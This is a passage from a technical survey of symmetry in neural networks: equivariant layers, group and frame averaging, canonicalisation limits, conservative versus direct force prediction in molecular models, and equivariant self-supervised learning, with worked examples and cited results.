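The proof uses the operation that replaces any matrix W with the average of ρ_out(g) W ρ_in(g)⁻¹ over the group. The result is always equivariant, and a matrix that is already equivariant doesn't change. The operation is therefore a projection onto the space of equivariant matrices, so its trace equals the dimension of that space. The formula follows because the map that sends W to AWB has trace tr(A)·tr(B), and ρ_in(g)⁻¹ has the same trace as ρ_in(g) for real matrices of a finite group.

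The trace of a permutation matrix is the number of positions that stay in place. For ten inputs and ten outputs, the identity keeps all ten in place and contributes 10² = 100. The other nine cyclic shifts keep none in place and contribute 0, so the average over all ten shifts is 100/10 = 10 free weights. For reorderings, the formula gives the average squared number of items that a random reordering keeps in place, which equals the sum over all pairs (i, j) of the probability that items i and j both stay in place. The ten pairs with i = j contribute 1/10 each and the other ninety contribute 1/90 each, so reorderings leave 2 free weights.

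| Group acting on ten numbers | Elements | Free weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identity only | 1 | 100 |
| Cyclic shifts | 10 | 10 |
| All reorderings | 3,628,800 | 2 |

The formula also works when the input and output transform differently. Consider linear maps from the four-pixel picture to an arrow. The identity has trace 4 on the pixels and trace 2 on the arrow. The other three rotations have trace 0 on the pixels, so they add nothing to the sum. The inner product is therefore (4 × 2)/4 = 2, which means there are two independent equivariant maps. One gives the arrow toward the bright side, and the other gives that arrow turned by 90 degrees. All other solutions are combinations of these two.

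Rotations in three dimensions restrict linear maps even further. Suppose W is an equivariant linear map from vectors to vectors. Rotations about the axis of a vector v leave v unchanged, so they must also leave Wv unchanged, which means Wv lies on the same axis. Since any axis can be rotated onto any other, W multiplies every vector by the same number. An equivariant linear map from scalars to vectors must be zero, because only the zero vector is unchanged by every rotation. For the same reason, a layer can't add a nonzero constant vector as a bias.

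Scalars and arrows are the two simplest *irreducible representations* of the rotation group. A representation is irreducible if it contains no smaller space, other than zero, that the group maps into itself. The rotation group has one for each degree l = 0, 1, 2, and so on, with 2l + 1 components. Lippmann and Hamprecht give the general rule for a layer that carries many features of each degree. The layer can mix features of the same degree freely, but it must use the same weights for all of their components, and it can't mix different degrees. A layer that turns 64 arrows into 64 arrows has 64² = 4,096 free weights, compared with 192² = 36,864 without the symmetry.

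### Equivariant layers as convolutions

Kondor and Trivedi (2018), in *On the Generalization of Equivariance and Convolution in Neural Networks*, proved that the circulant case is an example of a general rule. On a finite group, the convolution of a function f with a filter w is

(f ∗ w)(u) = Σ_v f(uv⁻¹) w(v).

For shifts, uv⁻¹ is subtraction. Their theorem covers networks that alternate linear maps with a nonlinear function applied to each unit separately. The group must be compact, as all finite groups and the rotations are. It must act on each layer by moving the positions of the units, and it must be able to move any position to any other. Under these conditions, every layer is equivariant if and only if every linear map is this generalised kind of convolution.

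A layer usually has fewer positions than the group has elements, so many of the filter's values must be equal. For reorderings of n items, only two distinct values remain, one for an item's effect on itself and one for its effect on any other item, which recovers a and b. Kondor and Trivedi also treat features attached to subsets of items, as in networks for graphs. Ten items form 45 pairs, so with one number per pair, an unconstrained layer has 45² = 2,025 weights, while an equivariant layer has three. These are for a pair's effect on itself, on pairs that share one item with it, and on pairs that share none.

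For images under quarter turns, a common design applies each filter in all four orientations and keeps the four resulting maps. Lippmann and Hamprecht call this step *lifting*. Turning the image turns each map and shifts the four maps in a cycle. Later layers convolve over position and orientation together. Memory and time grow with the number of group elements. In three dimensions, the choice of finite rotation groups is also limited. Apart from the groups built around a single axis, the only ones are the rotation groups of the Platonic solids, the largest of which has 60 elements. A model that uses one of these groups is exactly equivariant only to the rotations in that group.

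The theorem doesn't cover *attention*, the core operation in transformers, which combines its inputs using weights computed from those same inputs. Nyholm and colleagues extended the theory to such nonlinear layers. In their general form, a layer computes the output at each position by moving the whole input so that this position becomes the origin, and then applying the same rule at every position. Convolution is the special case in which the weights don't depend on the input. They proved that their form covers all equivariant maps in their setting, and derived standard attention and several equivariant designs from it.

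### Nonlinear functions

A network made only of linear maps is linear, so its layers need nonlinear functions between them. The usual choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero in each coordinate separately. A permutation matrix only moves numbers around, so it makes no difference whether ReLU comes before or after it. The same is true of any function that treats all coordinates alike. Ordinary nonlinear functions therefore preserve equivariance for shifts, reorderings and lifted features.

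Nonlinearities applied separately to each component of an arrow generally break equivariance. Lippmann and Hamprecht give the example of a half turn in the plane, which takes (1, 1) to (−1, −1). ReLU leaves the first arrow unchanged but sends the second to (0, 0). Choosing a different function doesn't help much. The function tanh satisfies tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), so it works for half turns and quarter turns, which only swap coordinates and change signs. But applying tanh to the arrow (1, 0) and then turning it by 45 degrees makes both coordinates about 0.54, while turning it first and then applying tanh makes both about 0.61.

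One replacement changes an arrow's length and keeps its direction. Rotations don't affect length, so the new length can be any function of the old one without breaking equivariance. For example, a rule that shortens arrows by 2 takes (3, 4), which has length 5, to (1.8, 2.4). Turning the original arrow by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3), which the rule takes to (−2.4, 1.8), the first result turned by 90 degrees. In another replacement, called a *gate*, the layer computes an extra scalar s for each arrow and multiplies the arrow by σ(s), where σ is an ordinary nonlinear function.

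*Tensor products* combine two arrows into new features, which lengths and gates don't do. The tensor product of two arrows u and v is the table of all nine products uᵢvⱼ. A rotation mixes these nine numbers with each other, but they can be recombined into three groups that don't mix. The first is the dot product, a scalar. The second is the three components of the cross product, and the third is five numbers that form a feature of degree 2. In general, the product of features of degrees l₁ and l₂ splits into one feature of each degree from |l₁ − l₂| to l₁ + l₂. The weights used in this split are fixed numbers called Clebsch–Gordan coefficients. Tensor products therefore let information pass between degrees, which linear layers don't allow.

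In *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026) represent many current models of atomic energies, including equivariant transformers, within one expansion built from products of functions of single particles. The drawback is computing time. According to Lippmann and Hamprecht, computing every product up to degree L in the obvious way takes time proportional to L⁶, so doubling L multiplies the time by 64. A newer method replaces the rotations in space with rotations about one axis. This reduces the time to L³, so doubling L multiplies it by 8.

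Once every layer is equivariant, the whole network is too. Suppose the first layer satisfies f₁(ρ₀(g)x) = ρ₁(g)f₁(x) and the second satisfies f₂(ρ₁(g)y) = ρ₂(g)f₂(y). Then

f₂(f₁(ρ₀(g)x)) = f₂(ρ₁(g)f₁(x)) = ρ₂(g)f₂(f₁(x)),

and repeating the step covers any number of layers. The only requirement is that each layer expects its input to transform in the way that the previous layer's output does. Adding an invariant last layer, such as a sum over all items, makes the whole network invariant.

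### Averaging over transformations

Designing special layers for every new group takes work, and the results often run slowly on hardware built for plain matrix multiplication. *Group averaging* leaves the architecture alone and makes any function f equivariant from the outside:

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g φ(g)⁻¹ f(g·x).

The procedure transforms the input by each element g of the group, applies f, undoes the transformation on the output with φ(g)⁻¹, and averages the results to give f̄(x). If the input is h·x, each term becomes φ(g)⁻¹ f(gh·x). Writing k for gh gives φ(g)⁻¹ = φ(h)φ(k)⁻¹, and k runs over the whole group as g does, so the average is φ(h) f̄(x), which makes f̄ equivariant. The outputs must be quantities that can be averaged, such as forces or class scores, and φ must act on them linearly.

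For example, let f multiply a pair of numbers by the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (4, 7), and let the group swap the two numbers. Swapping the inputs, applying f, and swapping the outputs back is the same as multiplying by the matrix with rows (7, 4) and (2, 1). The average of the two matrices has rows (4, 3) and (3, 4), which is aI + b11ᵀ with a = 1 and b = 3.

Averaging doesn't change a function that is already equivariant, so it doesn't rule out any equivariant function. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) notes that the average is the equivariant function closest to f in mean squared distance, so under suitable conditions averaging can't raise the expected squared error if the assumed symmetry is correct.

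Averaging over a group requires one run of the model for every element of the group. For reorderings of ten items, that is 3,628,800 runs per prediction, and for rotations the number is infinite. In *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2025) asked how many runs are necessary. They considered weighted averages that use the same transformations for every input, and required each average to work for every function in a given class.

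The number of reorderings needed to make a function f exactly invariant by averaging depends on the class of functions f belongs to. If f is a weighted sum of ten numbers, averaging over the ten cyclic shifts is enough to make it invariant under all reorderings, because each number is then multiplied by each weight once. Tahmasebi and Weber proved that once the class contains all polynomials up to a certain degree, which is at most 54 for ten numbers, an exact average needs all 3,628,800 reorderings.

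Approximate symmetry requires averaging over far fewer transformations. Tahmasebi and Weber proved that, for any class of functions, at most about (8/3)·ln|G|/ε transformations are needed to reduce the squared equivariance error to a fraction ε of its original value. For ten items and ε = 0.1, this is about 400. They prove this by picking the transformations at random and showing that such a choice usually works. For a single function fixed in advance, n random transformations reduce the squared error to 1/n of its original value on average, so ten would be enough. The factor ln|G| comes from requiring a single set of transformations to work for every function in the class. The bound grows as the requirement tightens, reaching about 40,000 for ε = 0.001.

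### Frames and standard poses

Choosing the transformations separately for each input can make even exact symmetry cheap. Puny, Atzmon and colleagues (2021), in *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design*, average over a small set F(x) of group elements called a *frame*:

f̄(x) = (1/|F(x)|) Σ φ(g) f(g⁻¹·x), summed over the g in F(x).

Each g in the frame describes a pose of the input, and applying g⁻¹ undoes that pose before the input reaches f. The frame must move with the input, so that F(h·x) consists of the elements hg for g in F(x). Each term for the input h·x is then φ(hg) f(g⁻¹h⁻¹h·x) = φ(h)φ(g) f(g⁻¹·x), so the average is multiplied by φ(h), as equivariance requires.

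For a set of points in space, Puny and colleagues compute the centre of the points and the three perpendicular directions given by principal component analysis, the first of which is the direction of greatest spread. Each direction can point either way, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to orient the axes, or 4 without reflections. Running the model once for each of the eight orientations gives exact equivariance to all shifts, rotations and reflections. Puny and colleagues also prove that the method preserves expressive power, meaning that if the original architecture can approximate a given equivariant function on the re-posed inputs, so can its frame-averaged version.

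The construction fails when the points spread equally in two directions, as the corners of a square do, because the axes are then arbitrary. A frame must also have at least as many elements as the input's stabiliser, so highly symmetric inputs need large frames.

A frame with a single element is a canonicalisation. Puny and colleagues give the example of a function of n numbers whose output should go up by t when all of them go up by t. Subtracting the average of the numbers from each one, applying any function, and adding the average back guarantees this. Each prediction needs only one run of the model. For molecules, another option is to give every atom its own standard pose, based on its neighbours. Lippmann and Hamprecht point out that the model then receives the same input for a chemical group wherever it occurs and however it is turned. But the same arrow has different coordinates in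 different poses, so the model has to convert between poses whenever it passes directional information from one atom to another.

Symmetric inputs may not have a single pose, as the plain square showed. A second problem also affects inputs with no symmetry. For some groups, every choice of standard form has jumps, so a tiny change in the input can produce a large change in its standard form. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) proved this in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* for reorderings of two or more points in two or more dimensions, and for rotations of at least d points in d dimensions, for d ≥ 2.

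A rule that lists points in a standard order can't always be continuous, as two opposite points on a circle show. If the circle turns slowly by 180 degrees, a continuous rule must keep the same point first throughout, because changing the order would be a jump. That point ends up where the second point started. But the two points together now occupy the same places as at the beginning, so the rule must return its original list, which is a contradiction. The argument doesn't apply to numbers on a line, because they can't trade places without passing through each other, and sorting them is continuous. For shifts, subtracting the first point's position from every point also gives a continuous standard form.

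For rotations of the plane, a natural canonicalisation rule is to turn the picture until the first point lies on the positive horizontal axis. If the first point is at (0.001, 0) and the second at (0, 1), the picture stays as it is. If the first point moves to (−0.001, 0), the picture makes a half turn and the second point lands at (0, −1). A network that uses the second point's position can therefore give a completely different answer after a change of 0.002 in its input. Dym and colleagues proved that canonicalisation keeps every continuous function continuous only if the standard form is continuous. Ma and colleagues attribute the poor performance of some canonicalisation methods to these jumps. The jumps may be rare in practice, however, since Lippmann and Hamprecht report that the poses of individual atoms are usually stable under random disturbances, especially after training on noisy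 data.

Dym and colleagues showed that, for reorderings of points in two or more dimensions, the only ordinary frame that always preserves continuity is the entire group, and that for rotations of the plane no finite ordinary frame does. Giving the poses unequal weights solves this problem. In the plane, a weighted frame can use one pose per point, which rotates that point onto the horizontal axis and is weighted by the point's distance from the centre. The weight falls to zero as the point approaches the centre, where its pose would jump. For ten points in space, weighted frames need at most 90 poses for rotations and, if no two points coincide, at most 27 for reorderings.

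### Gradients of invariant functions

An invariant network can produce equivariant outputs through its derivatives. For any group that acts by matrices, differentiating E(ρ(g)x) = E(x), as for the rotated molecule earlier, gives

∇E(ρ(g)x) = (ρ(g)ᵀ)⁻¹ ∇E(x).

The gradient is thus equivariant, with φ(g) = (ρ(g)ᵀ)⁻¹. For rotations, reflections and reorderings, φ(g) equals ρ(g), but for a stretch it does not. For example, the function E(x, y) = xy doesn't change when x doubles and y halves, but the first component of its gradient (y, x) halves and the second doubles.

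To predict forces, a designer can therefore build a network that computes a molecule's energy only from quantities that rotations and shifts don't change, such as the distances between atoms. Automatic differentiation, also used in training, then gives the forces from the energy's gradients. These forces rotate correctly even though no layer handles vectors. They also add up to zero, because moving all the atoms together by a small amount t changes the energy by t times the sum of the gradients, and a shift can't change the energy.

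Some equivariant force fields are not the gradient of any energy. One example is the force (−y, x) on a particle in the plane, which always points at right angles to the line from the origin. Rotating the particle's position about the origin rotates the force by the same angle, so the force is equivariant under rotations. But it does work 2π each time the particle goes counterclockwise around a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. A force that comes from an energy, called a *conservative* force, does no net work on a closed path, because the particle returns to its starting potential energy.

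*Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) gives a local test. The table of derivatives of every force component with respect to every coordinate must be symmetric. The circular force fails this test because the derivative of its first component with respect to y is −1, while the derivative of its second component with respect to x is +1.

### Predicting forces directly

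Some recent models predict forces directly instead of differentiating a predicted energy, mainly for speed. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, estimate that obtaining forces by differentiation takes two to three times as much computation as predicting them directly, and that training takes about three times as much. A simulation of moving atoms computes the forces at every time step, so the savings add up. But the forces are not guaranteed to be conservative unless the designer adds a further constraint.

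Bigi and colleagues trained two versions of one architecture on liquid water, one predicting forces directly and the other deriving them from a predicted energy. The direct version had about 30% higher force errors, 24.8 millielectronvolts per ångström compared with 19.4. One likely reason is that a direct prediction uses only the atom's own surroundings. When forces are derived from an energy, each atom's force also depends on how it affects its neighbours' energies, so the prediction effectively uses information from farther away. Consistent with this, increasing the number of layers from two to three helped the direct version much more.

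*ADAPT* (2025) reports the opposite ranking. Its model has separate networks for energy and forces, and both beat the best earlier models on the paper's benchmarks. But those comparisons are between different architectures, so they don't isolate the effect of direct prediction as the water experiment does.

To measure how far forces are from conservative, Bigi and colleagues divided the size of the antisymmetric part of the derivative table by the size of the whole table. This ratio is 0 for conservative forces and was only 0.004 for their direct water model. Even a violation this small can build up. Suppose a spring pulls a particle toward the centre of the plane with force −(x, y), and a faulty model adds 0.004 times the circular force, which also gives a ratio of 0.004. A particle circling in the direction of the extra force gains about 2.5% in energy per orbit, so its energy doubles about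 every 28 orbits.

In simulations of isolated water, where the total energy should stay constant, the direct model heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond. ORB, a general-purpose direct model that had not been trained on this water data, heated it ten times as fast.

A simulated thermostat can remove the extra heat, but Bigi and colleagues found that this distorts the results. A thermostat that acted strongly on each atom kept the average temperature right but made the molecules diffuse about five times more slowly. One that controlled only the total motion left the oxygen atoms about 10 degrees too hot and the hydrogen atoms about 4 degrees too cold. With the ORB model, the oxygen was 70 degrees too cold and the hydrogen 36 degrees too hot.

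The water models in this experiment were not built to be rotation-equivariant either, but they could learn rotations from rotated training examples. Models can't learn energy conservation this way because it isn't a symmetry of the inputs, so no transformed copy of an example demonstrates it. Training can include a penalty for asymmetric derivatives, but this requires a lot of computation. For models that predict both energies and forces, *MLIP Arena* (2025), a public benchmark, uses a check that requires less. It moves two identical atoms apart and compares the predicted force with the slope of the predicted energy.

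Bigi and colleagues recommend using both kinds of force. They move the atoms with direct forces and apply a correction from the conservative forces at every eighth step. If conservative forces take twice as long to compute, the simulation should take 1 + (2 − 1)/8 = 1.125 times as long as one using direct forces alone. In practice, it ran about 20% slower than a purely direct one, with results almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative model. Training can also use both, first fitting the network to direct forces and then fine-tuning its energy output so that the gradient gives accurate forces.

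## Whether hidden layers should keep or discard the transformation

A molecule's energy doesn't change when the molecule rotates, so a network that predicts it needs an invariant output. The hidden layers can convert the atom positions into invariant numbers at the start, such as distances and angles, and compute only with those. Or they can keep vectors and other equivariant features through most of the network and make the result invariant at the end. Both designs respect the symmetry exactly, but they can't always compute the same functions.

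A hidden layer can lose information the output needs if it makes the features of each part of the input invariant separately. Suppose a picture consists of two square four-pixel tiles, each with one white pixel, and the correct answer stays the same when both tiles turn by the same angle. There are 4 × 4 = 16 such pictures. Turning the tiles together sorts them into four orbits of four, one for each *relative pose*, the turn that carries one tile's pattern to the other's. A correct predictor may therefore need four different answers. If a hidden layer computes features of each tile that are invariant to turning that tile alone, the features also stay the same when the two tiles turn by different angles. These separate turns put all 16 pictures in one orbit, so the network must give them all the same answer and can't detect whether the two white pixels are in matching corners.

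Such a network computes F(r(x₁), r(x₂)), where r is invariant. Its output stays the same even when the two parts are transformed differently, by g₁ and g₂, although the task requires this only when both are transformed by the same g. If the parts have poses p₁ and p₂, their relative pose is p₁⁻¹p₂. Turning both parts by g preserves the relative pose, because (gp₁)⁻¹(gp₂) = p₁⁻¹p₂, but turning them differently changes it.

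### Two chains with the same local invariants

The same loss can occur in a molecule. Take a chain of four identical atoms with bonds between neighbours, bent into a U or a Z:

| Shape | Atom 1 | Atom 2 | Atom 3 | Atom 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Z | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |

The end atoms are 1 apart in the U and √5 ≈ 2.24 apart in the Z, so the two shapes can have different energies. Yet in both shapes, each end atom has one neighbour along the chain at distance 1, and each middle atom has two neighbours along the chain at distance 1 that form a right angle.

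Suppose each layer updates an atom's features using only its neighbours' features and the distances and angles around it. After one layer, the end atoms have some feature A and the middle atoms have some feature B, in both the U and the Z. In the next layer, each end atom combines its A with one B, and each middle atom combines its B with an A and a B at a right angle to each other. The results are again the same in both shapes. The same argument applies to every later layer, so the network can't distinguish the U from the Z, however deep it is or however it is trained.

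Two equivariant layers are enough to tell the U from the Z. The first layer adds up the arrows from each atom to its neighbours. Atom 2 gets (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1) in both shapes, while atom 3 gets (−1, 1) in the U and (−1, −1) in the Z. The second layer takes the dot product of these two sums, which is 0 in the U and −2 in the Z. The dot product is invariant because rotating the molecule rotates both sums by the same angle. If the first layer had kept only the length of each sum, both atoms would have the value √2 in both shapes, and the second layer could not use these values to tell the shapes apart.

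### What invariant layers can't compute

*On the Expressive Power of Geometric Graph Neural Networks* (Joshi, Bodnar and colleagues, 2023) turned this kind of example into a general theory. It compared networks in which each atom repeatedly combines its features with those of its neighbours to an idealised procedure that never loses information when combining them. In the equivariant version of this procedure, each atom passes on the full geometry of its surroundings, whereas in the invariant version it passes on only a label that is the same for all rotated and reflected copies of those surroundings.

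Joshi and colleagues proved that the equivariant version is strictly more powerful. If two molecules have the same bonds but differ within k steps of an atom, k rounds of the equivariant procedure can distinguish them. The invariant procedure can't distinguish them in any number of rounds if every atom's immediate surroundings are identical in both molecules apart from rotation or reflection. It therefore can't determine an atom's distance from the centre of the molecule, the volume of a box around the molecule, or a *dihedral angle*, the twist around a bond that separates the U from the Z. The paper compares this to the "Picasso problem" in computer vision, where a model that ignores position can't detect how the parts of a picture fit together.

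The gap disappears if all atoms are neighbours. In the four-atom chain, a link between atoms 1 and 4 immediately gives the model their distance, which is either 1 or √5. This is practical for small molecules, and Joshi and colleagues point to invariant transformers that do well on molecules with tens of atoms. But a protein fragment with 5,000 atoms has about 12.5 million pairs, compared with 75,000 if each atom has 30 neighbours. Another remedy, used in some invariant models, is to supply dihedral angles as inputs.

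Equivariant features can lose information too. In experiments on longer chains, Joshi and colleagues found that equivariant networks often needed more layers than the theory requires. They suspect that features of fixed size distort information as it travels from atom to atom. The problem was most evident in a network that stores only one arrow per atom.

Symmetric surroundings cause a different loss of information. If an atom has n ≥ 2 identical neighbours spaced evenly in a circle around it, the arrows to them add up to zero, so their sum can't record the ring's orientation. A feature of degree l can oscillate at most l times around the circle, and the neighbours' contributions cancel for any oscillation whose frequency isn't a multiple of n. Recording the orientation therefore takes features of degree n or higher. Joshi and colleagues trained single layers to distinguish two orientations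 of such structures, and the results followed this pattern exactly. With features up to degree 2, accuracy was 100% for two-fold symmetry and 50%, the same as guessing, for three-fold. With features up to degree 5, it was 100% for five-fold symmetry and 50% for ten-fold.

Kim (2026), in *Diagnosing Spectral Ceilings in Equivariant Neural Force Fields*, looked for a similar limit in trained networks. Kim added to aspirin data an artificial force that varied with direction at a chosen degree, then tested how well a small readout could recover it from a network with features up to degree 2. The readout multiplied pairs of features, and their products reach degree 4 at most. At degree 4, the readout recovered 91% of the advantage that a network with degree-4 features had over the original, compared with 8% at degree 5. The underlying theorem covers functions of a single direction, so it doesn't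 set a limit for whole networks with many atoms.

### The evidence from NequIP

A network that can distinguish more molecules doesn't necessarily have lower test error. An influential test came from NequIP, a network that Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues (2021) introduced in *E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Data-Efficient and Accurate Interatomic Potentials*. Most networks for atomic energies at the time used only scalar features. NequIP also gives each atom vectors and higher-degree features, which its layers combine through tensor products. The last layer keeps only a scalar for each atom. These scalars sum to the energy, whose gradient gives the forces.

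Setting the maximum degree to 0 removes every feature except the scalars and turns NequIP into a conventional invariant network. Batzner and colleagues could therefore vary the degree while leaving the rest of the design alone. The table gives average force errors in millielectronvolts per ångström on small molecules, with 950 training examples and 50 validation examples for each:

| Molecule | Degree 0 only | Up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 |
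|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 41.9 | 12.9 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Benzene | 10.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Ethanol | 13.7 | 7.6 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Toluene | 27.2 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Adding arrows accounts for most of the improvement on all four molecules, though it reduces the error by factors ranging from 1.8 for ethanol to about 26 for benzene.

Batzner and colleagues also trained NequIP on between 10 and 1,000 snapshots of liquid water. The equivariant versions had lower errors at every training set size, and their errors fell faster as the data grew. Test error often follows a power law aNᵇ in the number of examples N, so plotting log error against log N gives a straight line with slope b. With a slope of −0.3, ten times as much data halves the error, and with −0.5 it cuts the error to about a third. Earlier studies had found that the slope depends mainly on the data set and that a better method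 only moves the line down. Going from scalar to vector features made the line steeper, which surprised the researchers, while adding higher-order tensors only moved it down.

Using vectors also adds features and weights, which could have explained the result. Two scalar-only networks served as controls, one with as many weights as the degree-1 version and the other with as many features. The pattern was qualitatively the same in both comparisons.

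The scalar-only NequIP, however, is a weak representative of invariant networks because it uses only distances. On an older version of the aspirin data, the paper lists a force error of 58.5 for SchNet, which also uses only distances, and 21.6 for DimeNet, which adds angles. GemNet, which has a version that adds dihedral angles, reached 9.4. NequIP reached 8.2, and PaiNN, an equivariant network limited to vectors, reached 14.7. These networks differ in many other ways, but the figures suggest that richer invariants can close much of the gap.

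In the several years since the NequIP results, networks such as MACE, Allegro and Equiformer have kept its approach of passing equivariant features between atoms, and Lippmann and Hamprecht describe rotation-equivariant models as the backbone of many leading methods. But Kim notes that recent systems for predicting protein structure have moved away from strict rotational equivariance, and that people still choose the maximum degree by trial and error.

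### Inner products are enough

*Scalars are universal* (Villar, Hogg and colleagues, 2021) provides a theoretical counterpart to GemNet's accuracy by showing that invariant numbers are enough to express any function of vectors that is invariant or equivariant to rotations and reflections. The invariant case is a classical theorem. If two sets of vectors v₁, …, vₙ have the same table of inner products vᵢ·vⱼ, they differ only by a rotation or reflection. An invariant function gives both sets the same value, so it depends only on the table.

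For a function h that returns a vector, the result is

h(v₁, …, vₙ) = f₁v₁ + … + fₙvₙ,

where each coefficient f is a function of the inner products. To see why, suppose first that the output had a component at right angles to all the inputs. Reversing every direction at right angles to the inputs leaves the inputs unchanged, so equivariance requires the output to stay the same. But the reversal flips that component, which must therefore be zero. The output is thus a combination of the inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, its coefficients are unique, and comparing h(Qv₁, …, Qvₙ) with Qh(v₁, …, vₙ) for a rotation or reflection Q shows that Q leaves them unchanged. Villar and colleagues also prove the case of dependent inputs.

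The spring from the first section fits this form. If r is the arrow from the first atom to the second, the force on the second is −(1 − 1/|r|)r, where |r| is the square root of r·r. For r = (2, 0, 0), this gives (−1, 0, 0), as before. Magnetic forces also fit, although physicists write them with cross products. They contain one cross product inside another, and a × (b × c) = (a·c)b − (a·b)c, which is a combination of b and c with inner products as coefficients. A function that is equivariant to rotations but not reflections can also include a single cross product as an extra term.

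This theorem doesn't contradict the limits on invariant layers, because it assumes that all the inner products are available. If positions in the four-atom chain are measured from atom 2, the inner product of the positions of atoms 1 and 4 is 1 in the U and −1 in the Z. A layer that uses only immediate neighbours never computes this product. The important questions are therefore which invariants a network receives and how much computation they require.

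A thousand vectors have 500,500 inner products, counting each vector's product with itself. Villar and colleagues note that about (d + 1)n well-chosen inner products determine the rest for n vectors in d dimensions, or about 4,000 for a thousand vectors in three dimensions. Joshi and colleagues prove that a continuous description needs at least 3(n − 1) numbers, or 2,997 here, to distinguish all arrangements of n points in space up to rotation and renumbering. But if the choice of pairs depends on how the atoms are numbered, a model that uses the smaller set of inner products may no longer be equivariant to renumbering.

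Equivariant features offer another way to save work. Suppose a network needs the sum of all inner products between 100 arrows uᵢ in one region and 100 arrows vⱼ in another. Computing them separately takes 10,000 products. But

Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ·vⱼ = (Σᵢ uᵢ)·(Σⱼ vⱼ),

so each region can add up its own arrows and send a single arrow to be multiplied. The sum of the *squared* inner products works in the same way if each region sends the 3×3 matrix Σᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ, which contains features of degree 0 and 2. Higher powers need higher degrees. Villar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their approach. Methods that summarise distant groups of particles with tensors are concise, and doing the same with scalars alone is hard and may be impossible.

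Scalars can work very well when there are few inputs. Villar and colleagues gave inner products to ordinary networks and tested them on two small problems, including predicting the moment of inertia of five masses. These networks had lower test errors than specially designed equivariant networks and than ordinary networks trained with augmentation. Yao, Storey-Fisher and colleagues (2021), in *A simple equivariant machine learning method for dynamics based on scalars*, report that the approach was also more accurate and faster than the leading methods of the time on simulated physical systems.

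### Learning features before the task is known

Unlike the earlier cases, *self-supervised learning* trains a network to learn features from unlabelled data before the tasks that will use them are known. A common method trains the network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same photograph, and different features to different photographs. The features should become invariant to these alterations, such as cropping and changing the colours.

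Dangovski, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Equivariant Contrastive Learning*, tested whether invariance to each transformation helps or hurts. They started with a network trained to be invariant to cropping on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then added a second transformation and either trained the network to be invariant to it as well, or made the network sensitive to it by training it to predict from the features which transformation they had applied. Predicting the transformation is a looser requirement than equivariance because it does not specify a rule φ for how the features change.

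Sensitivity gave better features than invariance for quarter turns, up-down flips, blurring, inverting the colours and shuffling the four quarters of the picture, but worse features for left-right flips and removing colour. For quarter turns, a linear classifier trained on the features of a well-tuned network reached 92.0% accuracy with neither requirement, 94.1% with sensitivity and 86.3% with invariance. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, sensitivity raised accuracy by less, from 71.9% to 72.5% after the longest training.

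Dangovski and colleagues observe that sensitivity helped for transformations that disturb the usual arrangement of the data. Photographs are usually upright, and a network often has to recognise what a photograph shows to tell which way up it is. Predicting how a photograph has been rotated therefore encourages useful features, even if the later task, such as recognising a dog, doesn't need the angle.

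They found a similar effect in physics when predicting a property of light-guiding crystals that is exactly invariant to quarter turns of the crystal pattern. The error was 3.12% with ordinary self-supervised training, 3.14% with added invariance to quarter turns, and 3.09% with added sensitivity to whether a quarter turn had disturbed the pattern's mirror symmetry. The differences are small but exceed the variation between training sets.

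Sensitivity to a transformation doesn't guarantee that a feature is useful. A feature that records only the angle of a photograph is perfectly sensitive to rotation but contains no information about the object. *Understanding the Role of Equivariance in Self-supervised Learning* (2024) proves that, in an extreme case, perfect equivariance doesn't help feature learning.

### What a representation may discard

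A simple rule limits what features can leave out. Let r(x) be the features of input x, and suppose a later task computes its answer from them as f(x) = F(r(x)). If the features are invariant to g, then

f(g·x) = F(r(g·x)) = F(r(x)) = f(x),

so the task's answer must be invariant to g too. Features may therefore be invariant to a transformation only if every later task is. More generally, if two inputs have the same features, every later task must give them the same answer. A representation may discard only what no later task needs.

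Adding a task can rule out invariances that earlier tasks allowed. Features used to name a fruit may be able to ignore its colour and orientation, but judging whether the fruit is ripe requires its colour, and directing a robot's gripper to pick it up requires its orientation. Features used for all three tasks must therefore keep information about both. Ghaemi, Muller and Bakhtiari (2025) mention in *seq-JEPA* that features invariant to colour can't distinguish certain species of flowers and birds.

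The rule also applies inside a network, where the later task is whatever the remaining layers have to compute. If the network predicts a molecule's energy, a layer can discard the orientation of the whole molecule, but it must keep the orientation of one group of atoms relative to another unless some other feature records it.

However, the rule doesn't imply that features should keep everything else. Information that a task doesn't need can make the rest harder to use, especially for a linear classifier trained on few labels. One response is SIE, a method from *Self-Supervised Learning of Split Invariant Equivariant Representations* (Garrido, Najman and LeCun, 2023) that divides the features into an invariant part and an equivariant part. The paper also introduced 3DIEBench, a set of more than 2.5 million images of 3D objects in 55 classes with known rotations.

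Ghaemi and colleagues' network, seq-JEPA, also learns separate equivariant and invariant features, although its training objective does not require this split. The network receives several views of an object in sequence, along with the rotation from each view to the next. It computes features for each view, combines them into a summary, and uses the summary and the next rotation to predict the features of the next view. The features of single views become equivariant because predicting the next view requires the current orientation, while the summary of several views becomes largely invariant.

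One comparison on 3DIEBench included BYOL, which encourages invariance, and EquiMod and ContextSSL, which encourage equivariance. Simple predictors were trained on each method's features. One predicted the object's class, and another predicted the rotation between two views. The rotation score was 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than guessing the average.

| Method | Class accuracy | Rotation score |
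|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 82.9% | 0.12 |
| EquiMod | 84.3% | 0.32 |
| SIE | 77.5% | 0.58 |
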